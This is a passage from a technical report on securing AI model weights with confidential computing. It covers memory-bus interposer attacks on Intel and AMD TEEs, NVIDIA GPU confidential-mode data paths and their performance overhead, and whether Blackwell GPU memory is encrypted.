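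The planned solution is TDISP, a standard that lets a confidential VM check a PCIe device's identity and then allow it to read private memory directly, while IDE encrypts the connection between them. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that the CPU and GPU must both support TDISP, and that any PCIe switch between them must be able to pass encrypted traffic through. For GPUDirect RDMA, the network card must also support TDISP.

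Manufacturers have announced more features than operators can yet use. Intel's version of TDISP support is TDX Connect, which Intel (2026) promotes in its *Platform Security Report* as end-to-end protection for AI workloads, and AMD's is SEV-TIO. But Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that the hardware and driver support for running a GPU and network card together in a confidential VM was not yet shipping for their system, an Intel Xeon server with eight B200s. Neither they nor NVIDIA's release notes name a network card that can join a confidential VM. A buyer should ask the supplier for a combination of CPU, GPU, network card, PCIe switch and driver that works together, because a data sheet that lists one component as "TDISP-ready" doesn't show that the whole combination works.

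Even a complete TDISP system would leave plaintext inside the network card unless the GPU or the VM encrypted the data first. The VM would check the card's firmware, and the host could no longer read the traffic, but a flaw in that firmware would still expose every message.

### What memory encryption stops

Servers can encrypt memory in two ways that are easy to confuse. Whole-memory encryption, which Intel calls TME and AMD calls TSME, uses a single key that the processor creates at startup. The processor encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, so someone who removes a memory module can't read its contents. The host administrator can still read the data, because the processor decrypts it for every program, including the administrator's tools.

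A confidential VM has its own encryption key, and the processor also checks who is asking for the data. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that encryption alone stops a hypervisor from reading a VM's memory but not from tampering with it. The hypervisor could swap one page of memory for another, put back an old encrypted page, make two addresses share one page, or write random bytes. AMD's earlier versions, SEV and SEV-ES, had no defense against these attacks. SEV-SNP added a table that records who owns each page, and the hardware checks it. NVIDIA requires only SEV for its GPUs' confidential mode on AMD servers but recommends SEV-SNP.

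| Attacker | Whole-memory encryption | Confidential VM |
|---|---|---|
| Thief with a memory module | Stops | Stops |
| Host administrator | Does not stop | Designed to stop |
| Technician with a device on the memory bus | Hides most data | Hides most data, but researchers have broken it |

Operators should check that memory encryption is on, and check again after every firmware update. Constantin (2026), in *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM*, reported that an AMD firmware update had silently disabled whole-memory encryption on consumer Ryzen processors. It still worked on the professional versions, and AMD did not explain the change. These are not data-center chips, but the same kind of change on a server would be just as hard to notice without a check.

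### Attacks on the memory bus

Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that an attacker fits between a memory module and its socket. There it can observe or interfere with traffic between the module and the processor. All four attacks need physical access to the server, and the attacker also controls its software. Confidential computing is supposed to withstand an attacker who controls the software.

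| Attack | Memory and targets | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4, Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | The key that signs SGX attestations |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4, Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Protected data from cloud-type servers |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5, Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys and a signing key from inside an AMD confidential VM |
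| DDRop (2026) | DDR5, Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 in parts | The memory of a TDX VM in the default mode, and forged TDX attestations |

SGX is an older Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. It matters here because Intel also uses it to produce attestations for TDX. The figure for WireTap comes from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and the one for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, the university whose researchers built it. Such attacks once looked much less practical. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment, but they built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons.

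The first three attacks exploit the same weakness, deterministic encryption. The processor calculates the encrypted data *C* from the key *K*, the memory address *A* and the original data *P*, and from nothing else:

C = E(K, A, P)

If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same both times, so an observer can tell when a value repeats. If only a few values are possible, the observer can also list the encrypted version of each and look up which one appears. Chuang and colleagues used this to work out a secret signing key, piece by piece, from a single signing operation. Battering RAM exploits the same property by making two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so that data the processor encrypted for one use shows up in another (*TEE Anchor* (2026)).

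A dictionary is useless against the weights themselves because the cipher works on 16-byte blocks, and each block holds eight 16-bit weights, which gives 2¹²⁸ possible combinations. The weights are still at risk indirectly, because a thief who can forge attestations can ask a key server for the key that decrypts the weights.

Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from an Intel machine whose attestation status was fully up to date, which let them sign any TDX or SGX report they liked. They also found that they could present an NVIDIA GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. Using both, they ran a language-model service that had no hardware protection but still passed the checks for NVIDIA confidential computing. They didn't need to break into the GPU or extract a key from it, because the service, built on a toolkit called dstack, accepted a genuine GPU report without checking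 that the GPU belonged to the machine that sent it. A customer should therefore require evidence that ties the CPU and GPU reports to the same machine, although this won't help if the CPU's evidence is forged.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits a related gap: the encryption hides data but doesn't let the processor check whether it is current. The researchers made the memory ignore selected writes, so the processor read old data as if it were new. Asad and Grunseid's performance study describes TDX as detecting replayed memory, but *DDRop* shows that this doesn't hold against an attacker with an interposer. On a TDX server in its default integrity mode, the researchers switched a victim's VM into debug mode, copied its memory in plaintext, and restored the original settings so that the VM showed no sign of tampering. A stronger, optional TDX mode blocks this attack,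 but in both modes the researchers could give their own VM the fingerprint of a trusted one, which is enough for a key server to accept it.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that TEE.fail, the earlier DDR5 attack, had to slow down the memory bus to work with old lab equipment. DDRop runs at full speed, so an operator is less likely to notice it. After one visit to install the board, the attacker can do everything else through software.

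### What the vendors answered

Intel and AMD consider these attacks outside the scope of their products' protections. Intel acknowledges in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors, but keeps such physical attacks out of scope. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Both companies had responded similarly to Battering RAM, according to SecurityWeek, though Intel said its multi-key memory encryption could provide some extra protection. TDX is built on that feature, and the two later attacks broke TDX. The DDRop researchers told both companies in advance and coordinated publication with them.

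Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update could not change the memory encryption engine of existing processors, so the weakness will remain until operators replace them with processors of a new design. SGX on older consumer chips varied the encryption with every write and resisted this type of attack, but it protected at most 512 MB. Intel gave up that design so that servers could encrypt up to a terabyte.

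In the meantime, physical security has to make up for it. Chuang and colleagues recommend that customers verify where a machine is, or accept attestations only from a list of individual processors known to be in secure buildings. The second measure suits an AI company because it knows which servers it has bought or rented. The company would then reject a report signed with a key stolen from a processor outside the list. *TEE Anchor* proposes a similar scheme in which an organization vouches for the machines it runs.

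These measures don't stop an attacker who gets into the secure building. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and governments that legally compel access. The parts cost $159, which even RAND's weakest tier of attacker can afford, so protection depends on controlling who touches the servers and inspecting memory modules when they arrive and after repairs. The physical-access policy therefore belongs in the security case for the weights, alongside the encryption settings.

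### Attacks that need no hardware

A host administrator may not need an interposer, because *Mior* (2026) attacks SEV-SNP with software alone. It redirects traffic inside an AMD processor while the processor is setting up SEV-SNP, so the setup appears to succeed but leaves critical parts undone. A malicious hypervisor could then read and change a confidential VM's memory or forge its attestation. *SKYFALL* recovers data that a confidential VM leaves in an AMD processor's cache.

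Intel's design also leaks information. Intel's *TDXRay* (April 2026) responded to research in which a malicious host inferred sensitive data from how a confidential VM used memory, without decrypting any of it. Intel considers this a problem for software writers, who can prevent it by keeping memory accesses independent of secrets. This is difficult for AI services because they commonly begin by looking up each piece of a user's prompt in a table.

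These attacks are a greater concern than interposers for a company that rents servers, because anyone who takes over the host can try them remotely and on many machines at once. Firmware or software updates can fix some of these flaws, but not deterministic encryption. The key server should therefore refuse to release the weights to a machine whose attestation shows an outdated firmware version, and the operator should raise the minimum version each time a fix comes out.

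## Protecting transfers between CPU and GPU with confidential computing

In CC mode, a model's weights travel from the confidential VM to the GPU through a staging buffer that the host can read and a PCIe connection that the host controls. Software in the VM therefore encrypts the data before it leaves, and hardware in the GPU decrypts it on arrival. Outside researchers examined this route in detail and found no exposed weights or prompts, but they could not inspect the software that handles most of this data. The encryption makes copying several times slower.

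### From power-on to the first transfer

NVIDIA publishes only an outline of how CC mode starts. Gu and colleagues worked out much of the rest from NVIDIA's patents, its open-source driver code, and messages they intercepted between the driver and an H100.

An administrator turns on CC mode with a setting that takes effect when the GPU next resets. During the secure boot that follows, the GPU's internal processors run only firmware with a valid NVIDIA signature. One of these processors, the GPU System Processor (GSP), manages the GPU and takes commands from the driver. The driver delivers the GSP's firmware through ordinary memory that the host could alter, but altered firmware would fail the signature check.

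CC mode also blocks the ways a host normally inspects a GPU. It prevents access to the compute protected region and hides most control registers, the small storage locations that configure the chip and report its state. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, it limits the server's management controller to basic health information. It also turns off the debugging port and the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. A developer mode turns the counters back on but still encrypts as usual, so anyone approving a machine for production should check that its GPUs are not in that mode.

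Next, the driver in the VM and the firmware in the GPU agree on a master key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each side sends the other a number calculated from its own secret. Both can then calculate the same master key, but an eavesdropper who recorded the two numbers cannot. On an H100, the driver and firmware derive 44 working keys from the master key. The copy engines, which move data in and out of GPU memory, use 32 of them, and the rest protect commands, error reports and memory wiping. Copies to the GPU and copies from it use different keys, so one stolen key exposes only part of the traffic.

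The GPU next signs an attestation report with a key that it derives from its firmware and a secret built into the chip. The VM checks the certificates behind that signature against its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, because a tampered driver could supply a false one. It uses an NVIDIA online service to check whether any certificates have been revoked, then compares the fingerprints in the report with NVIDIA's published values. Programs can use the GPU only after these checks succeed. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026), attestation typically happens once, at startup, so it does not delay individual requests.

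Suppose the VM loads 140 GB of weights. It decrypts them from storage into its private memory. The CPU then encrypts them again, piece by piece, with one of the session keys and writes each piece to the staging buffer. A copy engine fetches the piece over PCIe, checks it, decrypts it and writes it to the compute protected region. Results return through the same steps in reverse. When the job ends, the GPU deletes its keys and wipes its memory before the host can see it again.

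A host administrator who copies the staging buffer, or a technician who probes the PCIe connection, gets only encrypted data. But because the CPU does its share of the encryption in software, the session keys are in the VM's private memory. An attack that reads this memory, such as the memory interposer attack on TDX, could expose the keys as well as the weights. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises the VM has effectively defeated the GPU's protection too.

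### How AES-GCM stops replay and tampering

CC mode encrypts these transfers with AES-GCM, using a 256-bit key. The method splits a message into 16-byte blocks and combines each one with a different block of random-looking data:

Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES(K, IV, i)

Here *P* is the original data, *C* is the encrypted data, *K* is the key, and *i* is the block's position in the message. The operation ⊕ compares two blocks bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The IV, or initialization vector, is a 96-bit number that increases with every message, so the same weights produce different encrypted data each time the VM sends them. The CPU memory encryption that TEE.fail exploited has no such counter.

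The counter must never repeat under the same key. Yang and Jog, in *LÆGIS* (2026), explain why. If two messages used the same key and IV, an eavesdropper could combine them and cancel out the AES part:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

If two messages are encrypted with the same key and counter value, XORing the ciphertexts shows exactly where the original messages differ. A 96-bit counter allows about 8 × 10²⁸ messages, so it will not run out in practice. NVIDIA's software can also replace a key during a job, but the release notes for the 580 driver series list this as unsupported for at least one Blackwell configuration. If a job runs for months on the same key, anyone who records the traffic and later steals the key can decrypt more of it.

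Encryption alone would not stop tampering. An attacker who doesn't know the key can still flip a bit of *P* by flipping the matching bit of *C*, which could change the sign of a weight. The sender therefore attaches a tag, a short code calculated from the key, the IV and the encrypted data. The receiver recalculates the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ.

The same check stops replay. Suppose the VM has sent seven messages, so the next is number 8, and the host resends a copy of number 5. The GPU uses its own counter and ignores any number supplied with the message. It calculates the tag using 8, finds that the result doesn't match the tag on message 5, and reports an error. Swapping two messages or dropping one causes the same failure. The host can still block the traffic.

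AES-GCM does not hide message length, so a host administrator can see how much data moves between the CPU and GPU and when. If the GPU returns an answer one token at a time to a single user, the administrator may be able to estimate the answer's length from this traffic.

### What a host administrator can still see

Gu and colleagues tested CC mode on a server with eight H100s and two AMD processors that support SEV-SNP. They assigned one GPU at a time to a confidential VM, because their system did not support confidential jobs across several GPUs. They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted calls to the encryption library, and inspected the shared memory from the host. They found six paths by which data moves between the VM and the GPU.

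| Path | What it carries | Protection found | What the host can still see or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management commands | Instructions from the driver to the GSP, and replies | Contents encrypted | Queue positions, sequence numbers and message sizes |
| Management transfers | Small reads and writes of GPU memory | Encrypted | How long each transfer takes |
| Memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | Encrypted | When a new report arrives |
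| Unified memory | Commands that move data between CPU and GPU memory | Mostly encrypted, with setup commands signed only | The setup queue and its completion signals |
| Memory wiping | Commands to erase freed memory | Signed but not encrypted | The commands and their completion signals |
| CUDA | Weights, prompts, results and GPU programs | Unknown, because the software is closed | Unknown |

None of the confirmed leaks exposed weights, prompts or activations. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of management command and found that the contents were encrypted but most of the information around them was readable. For example, a message that takes up several slots in the queue often reveals its command type. An attacker could also change the queue positions to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands, which might disrupt a job. The researchers did not use this to steal data.

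They also timed 4,394 management transfers. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so an observer could tell large transfers from small ones. The researchers recommend making all these operations take the same time or adding random delays. The timing leaks some information about the driver's activity but not the contents of a transfer.

Of the metadata problems, the one in memory wiping comes closest to exposing model data. The GPU processor that erases memory can decrypt messages but cannot encrypt them, so it sends an unprotected signal when a wipe has finished. A forged signal might lead the driver to treat memory as clean before the wipe has finished, although nobody has shown that data leaks this way. Newer drivers have a separate encryption key for wiping commands, but Gu and colleagues found that the software did not yet use it.

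The largest gap in the study is how CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, uses the keys it requests. CUDA handles most of the model data, but the researchers could see only which keys it requested. Two performance studies provide indirect evidence that CUDA encrypts large copies. Asad and Grunseid monitored the VM's decryption calls while a GPU sent it 8.25 GiB of data, and the calls covered 8.44 GiB. Yin and Wang switched off the CPU's built-in encryption instructions, and two-way copying fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB per second. Neither test covered smaller items, such as the settings that CUDA sends with each GPU program.

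Gu and colleagues also checked what the host could read from the GPU's control registers. They scanned a 16 MB address range in steps of four bytes, about 4.2 million reads. The share of reads that returned a value other than zero or an error code fell from 7.94% with CC mode off to 0.02% (1,042 locations) with it on. NVIDIA does not document what most of these registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ones still readable matter. A zero can mean either that the firewall is hiding a register or that nothing is there.

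The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but their paper does not include a reply from the company. They ask NVIDIA to explain the exposed registers and to encrypt the remaining metadata. Their results apply to the H100 with two driver versions. NVIDIA has since moved some security functions to different processors on Blackwell, so a newer system could leak more or less.

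### How TDISP and IDE would replace the staging buffer

With TDISP, a GPU could use the VM's private memory directly after the VM accepts the GPU. First, a trusted component on the CPU side opens an authenticated session with its counterpart in the GPU and checks the GPU's identity and firmware. The two sides set up IDE encryption in the PCIe hardware at both ends of the connection. TDISP then locks the GPU's configuration so that the host cannot change it unnoticed. Finally, the VM examines the evidence about the GPU and accepts or rejects it.

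After the VM accepts the GPU, the IOMMU allows the GPU to read and write the VM's private memory. Intel's design marks each trusted PCIe packet with a bit so that the hardware can distinguish it from ordinary traffic. The GPU would load the 140 GB of weights directly from private memory, without the CPU first having to encrypt them in software or copy them into a shared buffer.

This should improve security as well as speed. Gu and colleagues point out that with staging buffers, programmers have to decide which data to encrypt and may miss some. With TDISP, the command queues could also move into private memory, which would hide much of the metadata that the host can now read. However, the VM has to trust the GPU more. A GPU in today's CC mode can reach only shared memory, but one with malicious firmware that passed the TDISP checks could read the VM's private data directly.

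The hardware arrived well before the software. Intel reported that its Xeon 6 processors supported TDX Connect, its version of TDISP support, but expected operating-system support only later in 2025. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added PCIe device authentication and link encryption, with a driver for AMD's SEV-TIO. The kernel's *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'*, the note accompanying this code, describes it as useful against interposers on the PCIe connection and leaves confidential device assignment to a later phase. Link encryption alone does not keep data from a host administrator, who can read ordinary memory at the CPU end of the link.

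In February, Kardashevskiy (2026) posted code for AMD systems in the patch series *PCI/TSM* and listed four phases of work: link encryption, locking and accepting a device, direct access to private memory, and full device attestation. In March, Xu (2026) posted another series titled *PCI/TSM*, with 31 patches to set up link encryption on Intel's TDX. Posting a patch only starts its review, and a cloud provider needs all four phases to work with its own CPUs, GPUs and drivers.

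Gu and colleagues cite release notes for NVIDIA's 590 driver, which still limited both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs to staging buffers for encrypted transfers. Asad and Grunseid used a newer driver in June 2026 and also had no working TDISP. The benchmark NVIDIA published that July ran on a host with Linux 6.17, which predates the link encryption code. A buyer in late 2026 should therefore assume that a system uses staging buffers unless the supplier can demonstrate a GPU reading a confidential VM's private memory directly.

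### Why copying slows down

Computation inside the GPU is almost as fast with CC mode on as with it off. Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications at 99.8% of normal speed on a B300. The slowdown comes from moving data and commands between the VM and the GPU.

Most public measurements of this performance loss on Blackwell come from companies with a commercial interest in the technology. Asad and Grunseid work for the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala, another such company. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports tests done for Tinfoil, which sells AI services that run in confidential VMs. These companies benefit if customers see the loss as manageable, but all three studies also report large losses. Their main results for copying speed are similar, which makes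 those figures more credible than any one company's claim.

The copying speeds below are for data going from the CPU to the GPU. A context is a program's session with the GPU.

| Test | GPU | CC off, GB per second | CC on, GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and Wang, one context | B300 | 55.5 | 11.3 |
| Yin and Wang, one context | H200 | 55.3 | 10.0 |
| Yin and Wang, best result with many processes | B300 | 55.6 | 34.2 |
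| Asad and Grunseid, different transfer sizes on one GPU | B200 | Not reported | 9.6 at 64 MB |
| Asad and Grunseid, figure given with a four-GPU NVLink test | B200 | 51.6 | 3.5 |
| Verma and Drean, pinned memory | B300 | 55.7 | 4 to 11 |
| Verma and Drean, ordinary memory | B300 | 19.2 | 15.0 |

Asad and Grunseid's two figures, about 10 GB per second and 3.5 GB per second, differ by almost a factor of three. The higher figure comes from a test they describe in detail, and it agrees with Yin and Wang's results. Asad and Grunseid do not explain how they measured the lower one. It could reflect the multi-GPU mode, which also slows the sending of commands, but they did not test this. An operator planning for one GPU should use 10 to 12 GB per second per context and measure a multi-GPU system separately.

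At 11.3 GB per second, 140 GB of weights would take about 12 seconds to reach the GPU, compared with 2.5 seconds at normal speed. Poorly adapted software can take far longer. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model with a standard loader in CC mode. They cut this to 8.4 seconds by preparing eight contexts in advance and copying through them all at once.

The two studies explain the speed limit differently. Asad and Grunseid attribute it to encryption, which runs on only one CPU core at a time for each GPU. Using 16 threads instead of one cut their transfer speed from 10.2 to 5.4 GB per second. Yin and Wang attribute the limit to a small pool of secure copy channels in the GPU, because adding contexts raised the speed but adding parallel streams within one context did not. They argue that encryption speed is not the limit, since turning off the CPU's widest encryption instructions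 slowed copying by only 3.4%. Asad and Grunseid's thread test used a single context, so their results are compatible with a limit on each context.

Verma and Drean found that in CC mode, copies were faster with ordinary memory than with pinned memory, which is usually recommended for speed. They do not know why. Unified memory, which moves data automatically and lets a program use more memory than the GPU has, is slower still. Yang and Jog, at the University of Virginia, measured its encryption speed at 1.3 GB per second, which is low because the Linux encryption code it uses does not run in parallel. At that speed, encrypting 140 GB would take 108 seconds. The counter adds to the delay because the CPU must encrypt pages in the order the GPU requests them, so it cannot easily encrypt them ahead of time. In simulations, Yang and Jog stored separate counters for each page in GPU memory so that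 the CPU could encrypt early, which made programs 2.22 times as fast on average.

### Why answers slow down

When a model generates an answer, very little data crosses the PCIe connection, but many commands do. The CPU sends a command through the encrypted channel each time it starts a calculation on the GPU, which is called a kernel launch. Asad and Grunseid found that CC mode raised the time for one launch from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. With eight GPUs, a launch took about 31 microseconds.

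They tested vLLM, a popular program for serving models, with a model of 9 billion parameters. It needed about 185 launches for each step, in which it generates one token for every active request. The expected delay is

185 × 12 microseconds = 2.2 milliseconds

per step, close to the measured increase from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. The remedy is to record a sequence of launches as a CUDA graph, which the CPU can start with a single command. In a simplified test with 181 launches per step, CC mode made each step take 2.41 times as long without a graph, but only 1.04 times as long when one graph covered the whole step.

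Yin and Wang found a different main cause when they tested vLLM with a 27-billion-parameter model and 128 simultaneous requests. Nearly all the slowdown came from 1,138 small copies to the GPU, which took 44 times as long as usual. CC mode added 8.7 milliseconds to each step, and launches would explain only about a quarter of that if this larger model needed a similar number of them. The best fix therefore depends on the model and the number of users, so an operator should profile the actual workload before choosing one.

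Software that overlaps CPU and GPU work can lose even more performance. Normally, the CPU requests the latest token and prepares the next step while the GPU sends it. In CC mode, the request blocks the CPU until the copy finishes, so the CPU can't prepare the next step and the GPU sits idle. Updated versions of some serving programs move this wait to a separate thread. Yin and Wang got much of the same benefit on one B300 by turning off vLLM's overlapping schedule. Throughput in CC mode rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 without CC mode.

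| Test | Throughput lost in CC mode |
|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, standard SGLang with an 8-billion-parameter model on one B200 | 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, modified SGLang with a 72-billion-parameter model on one B200 | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
| Yin and Wang, a B300 with a limited rate of requests | 1.1% |
| Yin and Wang, a B300 running a mixture-of-experts model | 27.6% |
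| NVIDIA, modified SGLang on a B300 system | 1.0% to 7.5% |

SGLang is another serving program. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The first two rows suggest that software changes can remove almost all of the loss, but the models also differ, and fixed delays slow larger models proportionally less. The 1.1% result shows little about the GPU's maximum capacity, because requests arrived at a fixed, low rate that left the GPU with spare time. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance in its post, but only two of its 14 test settings reached that level.

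Services that answer one user at a time, or that use techniques with many exchanges between CPU and GPU, can lose more than 39%. Speculative decoding, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together, normally speeds up answers. But on a single Blackwell GPU, Verma and Drean found that it raised the overhead of CC mode from 21–26% to about 70%.

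## Deciding how far to trust GPU memory

Weights sent over the encrypted PCIe connection stay encrypted until a copy engine decrypts them into the GPU's own memory (HBM). In NVIDIA's H100, they then stay there as plaintext for as long as the model runs. The best evidence indicates that the newer B200 and B300 work the same way, although two papers suggest otherwise. Confidential computing (CC) mode is designed to stop the host from reading this memory, but it isn't designed to stop a laboratory that can open the chip package.

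### Who can read the weights in HBM

A GPU generating text has to read nearly all of the model's weights at every step. The HBM in a B200 delivers 8 TB per second, according to freeCodeCamp, so reading the 140 GB of weights in the example once takes at least 17.5 milliseconds. Slowing the memory would slow every answer, and Jain and colleagues give this as the reason HBM is unencrypted.

Only the GPU's computing cores need plaintext, so a GPU could keep its memory encrypted and decrypt data in the memory controller, as CPUs do for confidential VMs. NVIDIA left the H100's HBM unencrypted because it considers memory inside the package safe from common physical attack tools such as interposers.

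With CC mode off, the host can read GPU memory. A PCIe device maps parts of itself to addresses that the CPU can read and write, through windows called base address registers (BARs). Gu and colleagues explain that a host administrator can use these windows to read or change the GPU's control registers and memory. This requires no flaw in the GPU and no access to the serving software.

With CC mode on, the GPU divides its memory into the compute protected region and an unprotected part. A hardware firewall blocks the CPU from the whole protected region and from most control registers, and another firewall blocks other GPUs on NVLink. Asad and Grunseid found that CC mode reserves only a fixed 700 MB on a B200, which has 183 GB of usable memory.

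The hardware also restricts what the GPU's own engines can do with plaintext. Once a compute engine has accessed the protected region, any attempt to access memory outside it causes a fault. Programs must move data out through the copy engines, which encrypt it. A faulty or malicious GPU program therefore can't write the weights in plaintext to memory that the host can read. NVIDIA adapted this idea from copy protection for films, where a GPU kept decoded video in a region that other engines could not copy from.

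The firewall doesn't help if someone takes over the confidential VM, and a flaw in the GPU's firmware could open the protected region to the host. Gu and colleagues scanned an H100's window for control registers but not its window for memory. An operator with a test machine could scan the memory window too.

### Whether Blackwell encrypts HBM

Memory encryption would mainly stop physical attacks. If the memory controller decrypts data for every request the firewall allows, an attacker who gets past the firewall still receives plaintext. The dispute over HBM encryption therefore matters little to an operator who worries only about host administrators.

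The clearest claim that Blackwell encrypts HBM comes from Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*. They tested an H100, whose HBM they describe as unencrypted, and wrote that its successor, the B100, adds HBM encryption. They give no source for this, and they did not test a B100 because no cloud provider offered one in CC mode at the time. They expected the B100's encryption to add noticeable overhead, as memory encryption had in their CPU tests, but Yin and Wang later found almost no loss in computing speed on a B300.

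Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that CC mode keeps weights encrypted in GPU memory (HBM). But their list of what it encrypts on their B200 system includes copies over PCIe, the command channel and NVLink, and not HBM. They measure performance and take the security guarantees as given, so their introduction is weak evidence that GPU memory is encrypted.

The evidence that HBM is unencrypted is also weaker than it looks. Gu and colleagues studied the H100, so their findings can't settle the question for Blackwell. Yin and Wang describe HBM as protected by a firewall and not encrypted, but they cite Gu and colleagues for this. Jain and colleagues describe HBM the same way for both generations. Tinfoil (2026) lists CPU memory, PCIe traffic and NVLink traffic as encrypted in CC mode and excludes HBM from the list.

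Yin and Wang's speed tests don't show whether GPU memory is encrypted either. On a B300, a chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications took only 0.12% longer with CC mode on, which could mean that the memory is unencrypted or that the encryption hardware is fast enough to add almost no delay. In a separate memory test, CC mode reduced speed from 3,156 to 2,879 GB per second. Encryption could cause that drop, but so could a few slower kernel launches, since the difference is only about 33 microseconds per GiB. The test also reached less than half the memory's maximum speed.

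NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes are more useful. They have separate entries for the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell server card. According to the RTX PRO 6000 entry, the card encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory. The B200 entry describes the same CC mode but has no such statement. This difference makes sense because the RTX PRO 6000 uses GDDR7 memory chips outside the GPU package, where a technician could reach the wires.

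NVIDIA's 2026 post on CC mode lists NVLink encryption for the B200 and B300, but not memory encryption. For the next generation, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* states that a Vera Rubin rack protects GPU execution, memory and register states. This may not mean the memory is encrypted, since CC mode already protects the H100's memory with a firewall. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Vera Rubin encrypts data traveling between GPUs and CPUs, which is link encryption.

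| GPU | Memory | What NVIDIA's documents support | Assumption to plan with |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | HBM in the package | Not encrypted | Plaintext |
| B200 and B300 | HBM in the package | NVLink encryption, with no mention of HBM encryption | Plaintext |
| RTX PRO 6000 | GDDR7 outside the package | Encrypted memory traffic | Encrypted, after checking the setting |
| Rubin | HBM in the package | "Protected" memory, with no method given | Plaintext until NVIDIA specifies encryption |

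In NVIDIA's white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys that encrypt and decrypt the memories of both the virtual machine and the GPU, which could suggest that Blackwell encrypts its HBM. But the sentence covers Hopper as well as Blackwell, and Hopper's HBM is unencrypted, so it can't show that Blackwell is different. Still, leaving a feature out of a document is weaker evidence of its absence than denying that it exists. A buyer who needs certainty should ask NVIDIA for a written answer about the exact model.

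NVIDIA's *Device Queries* documents a function, nvmlDeviceGetDramEncryptionMode, that operators can also use to check whether a GPU's memory encryption is on. It works only on Blackwell or newer GPUs that support the feature, and a change of setting takes effect after a reboot. A "not supported" result from a B200 would be good evidence that data in its HBM is unencrypted. On an RTX PRO 6000, the operator should check the current setting as well as the product name.

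None of this evidence applies to AMD's accelerators, which have their own memory controllers and firmware. Buyers should ask AMD whether the accelerator encrypts its memory and whether a hardware firewall blocks the host from accessing it. Support for AMD's SEV-SNP isn't evidence of either, because SEV-SNP protects the CPU's memory.

### Encrypting 8 TB per second

The usual argument against HBM encryption is speed. At the 13.9 GB per second that Asad and Grunseid measured for one CPU core, keeping up with a B200's memory would take

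8,000 / 13.9 ≈ 576 cores

That rules out encrypting HBM in software on the CPU, but nobody would design it that way. Even CPUs encrypt their own memory with dedicated circuits in the memory controller rather than with their cores.

As a rough estimate, a dedicated AES circuit can process one 16-byte block per clock tick. At 2 GHz, it would encrypt 32 GB per second, so 250 such circuits would match the bandwidth of the B200's HBM. That is a lot of circuitry, but plausible on a chip this large.

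NVIDIA already encrypts at high speeds elsewhere. The RTX PRO 6000 has a memory bandwidth of 1,597 GB per second (NVIDIA, 2025), about a fifth of the B200's. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* says Blackwell has hardware to encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* gives Rubin's NVLink speed as 3.6 TB per second per GPU, twice Blackwell's, so Blackwell's encryption hardware has to handle about 1.8 TB per second.

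Encrypting HBM takes chip area and power and adds delay, and the amounts depend on how strong the encryption is. Encryption without a changing counter would share the weakness that TEE.fail exploited in CPU memory. Detecting tampering also takes memory. A 16-byte tag for every 128 bytes, for example, would add 17.5 GB to the 140 GB of weights, and the GPU would have to read the tags along with the weights. This overhead is a good reason for NVIDIA to leave HBM unencrypted, but it doesn't prove that it did. The overhead also grows with each generation as memory bandwidth rises. CRN Asia reports 22 TB per second for Rubin's HBM, 14 times the bandwidth of the RTX PRO 6000.

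### What it would take to probe the package

NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from CC mode's protection, and Gu and colleagues count opening the package to probe HBM as one of these attacks. They consider it technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

HBM is harder to tap than ordinary server memory because of how it is wired. An ordinary memory module plugs into a socket, where an attacker can fit an interposer. HBM has no socket, and each stack connects to the GPU inside the package through 1,024 data wires that are far too fine for ordinary probes. A B200 has eight stacks, for a total of 8,192 data wires, each carrying about 8 gigabits per second. An attacker would need to record the signals on most of these wires to reassemble the weights.

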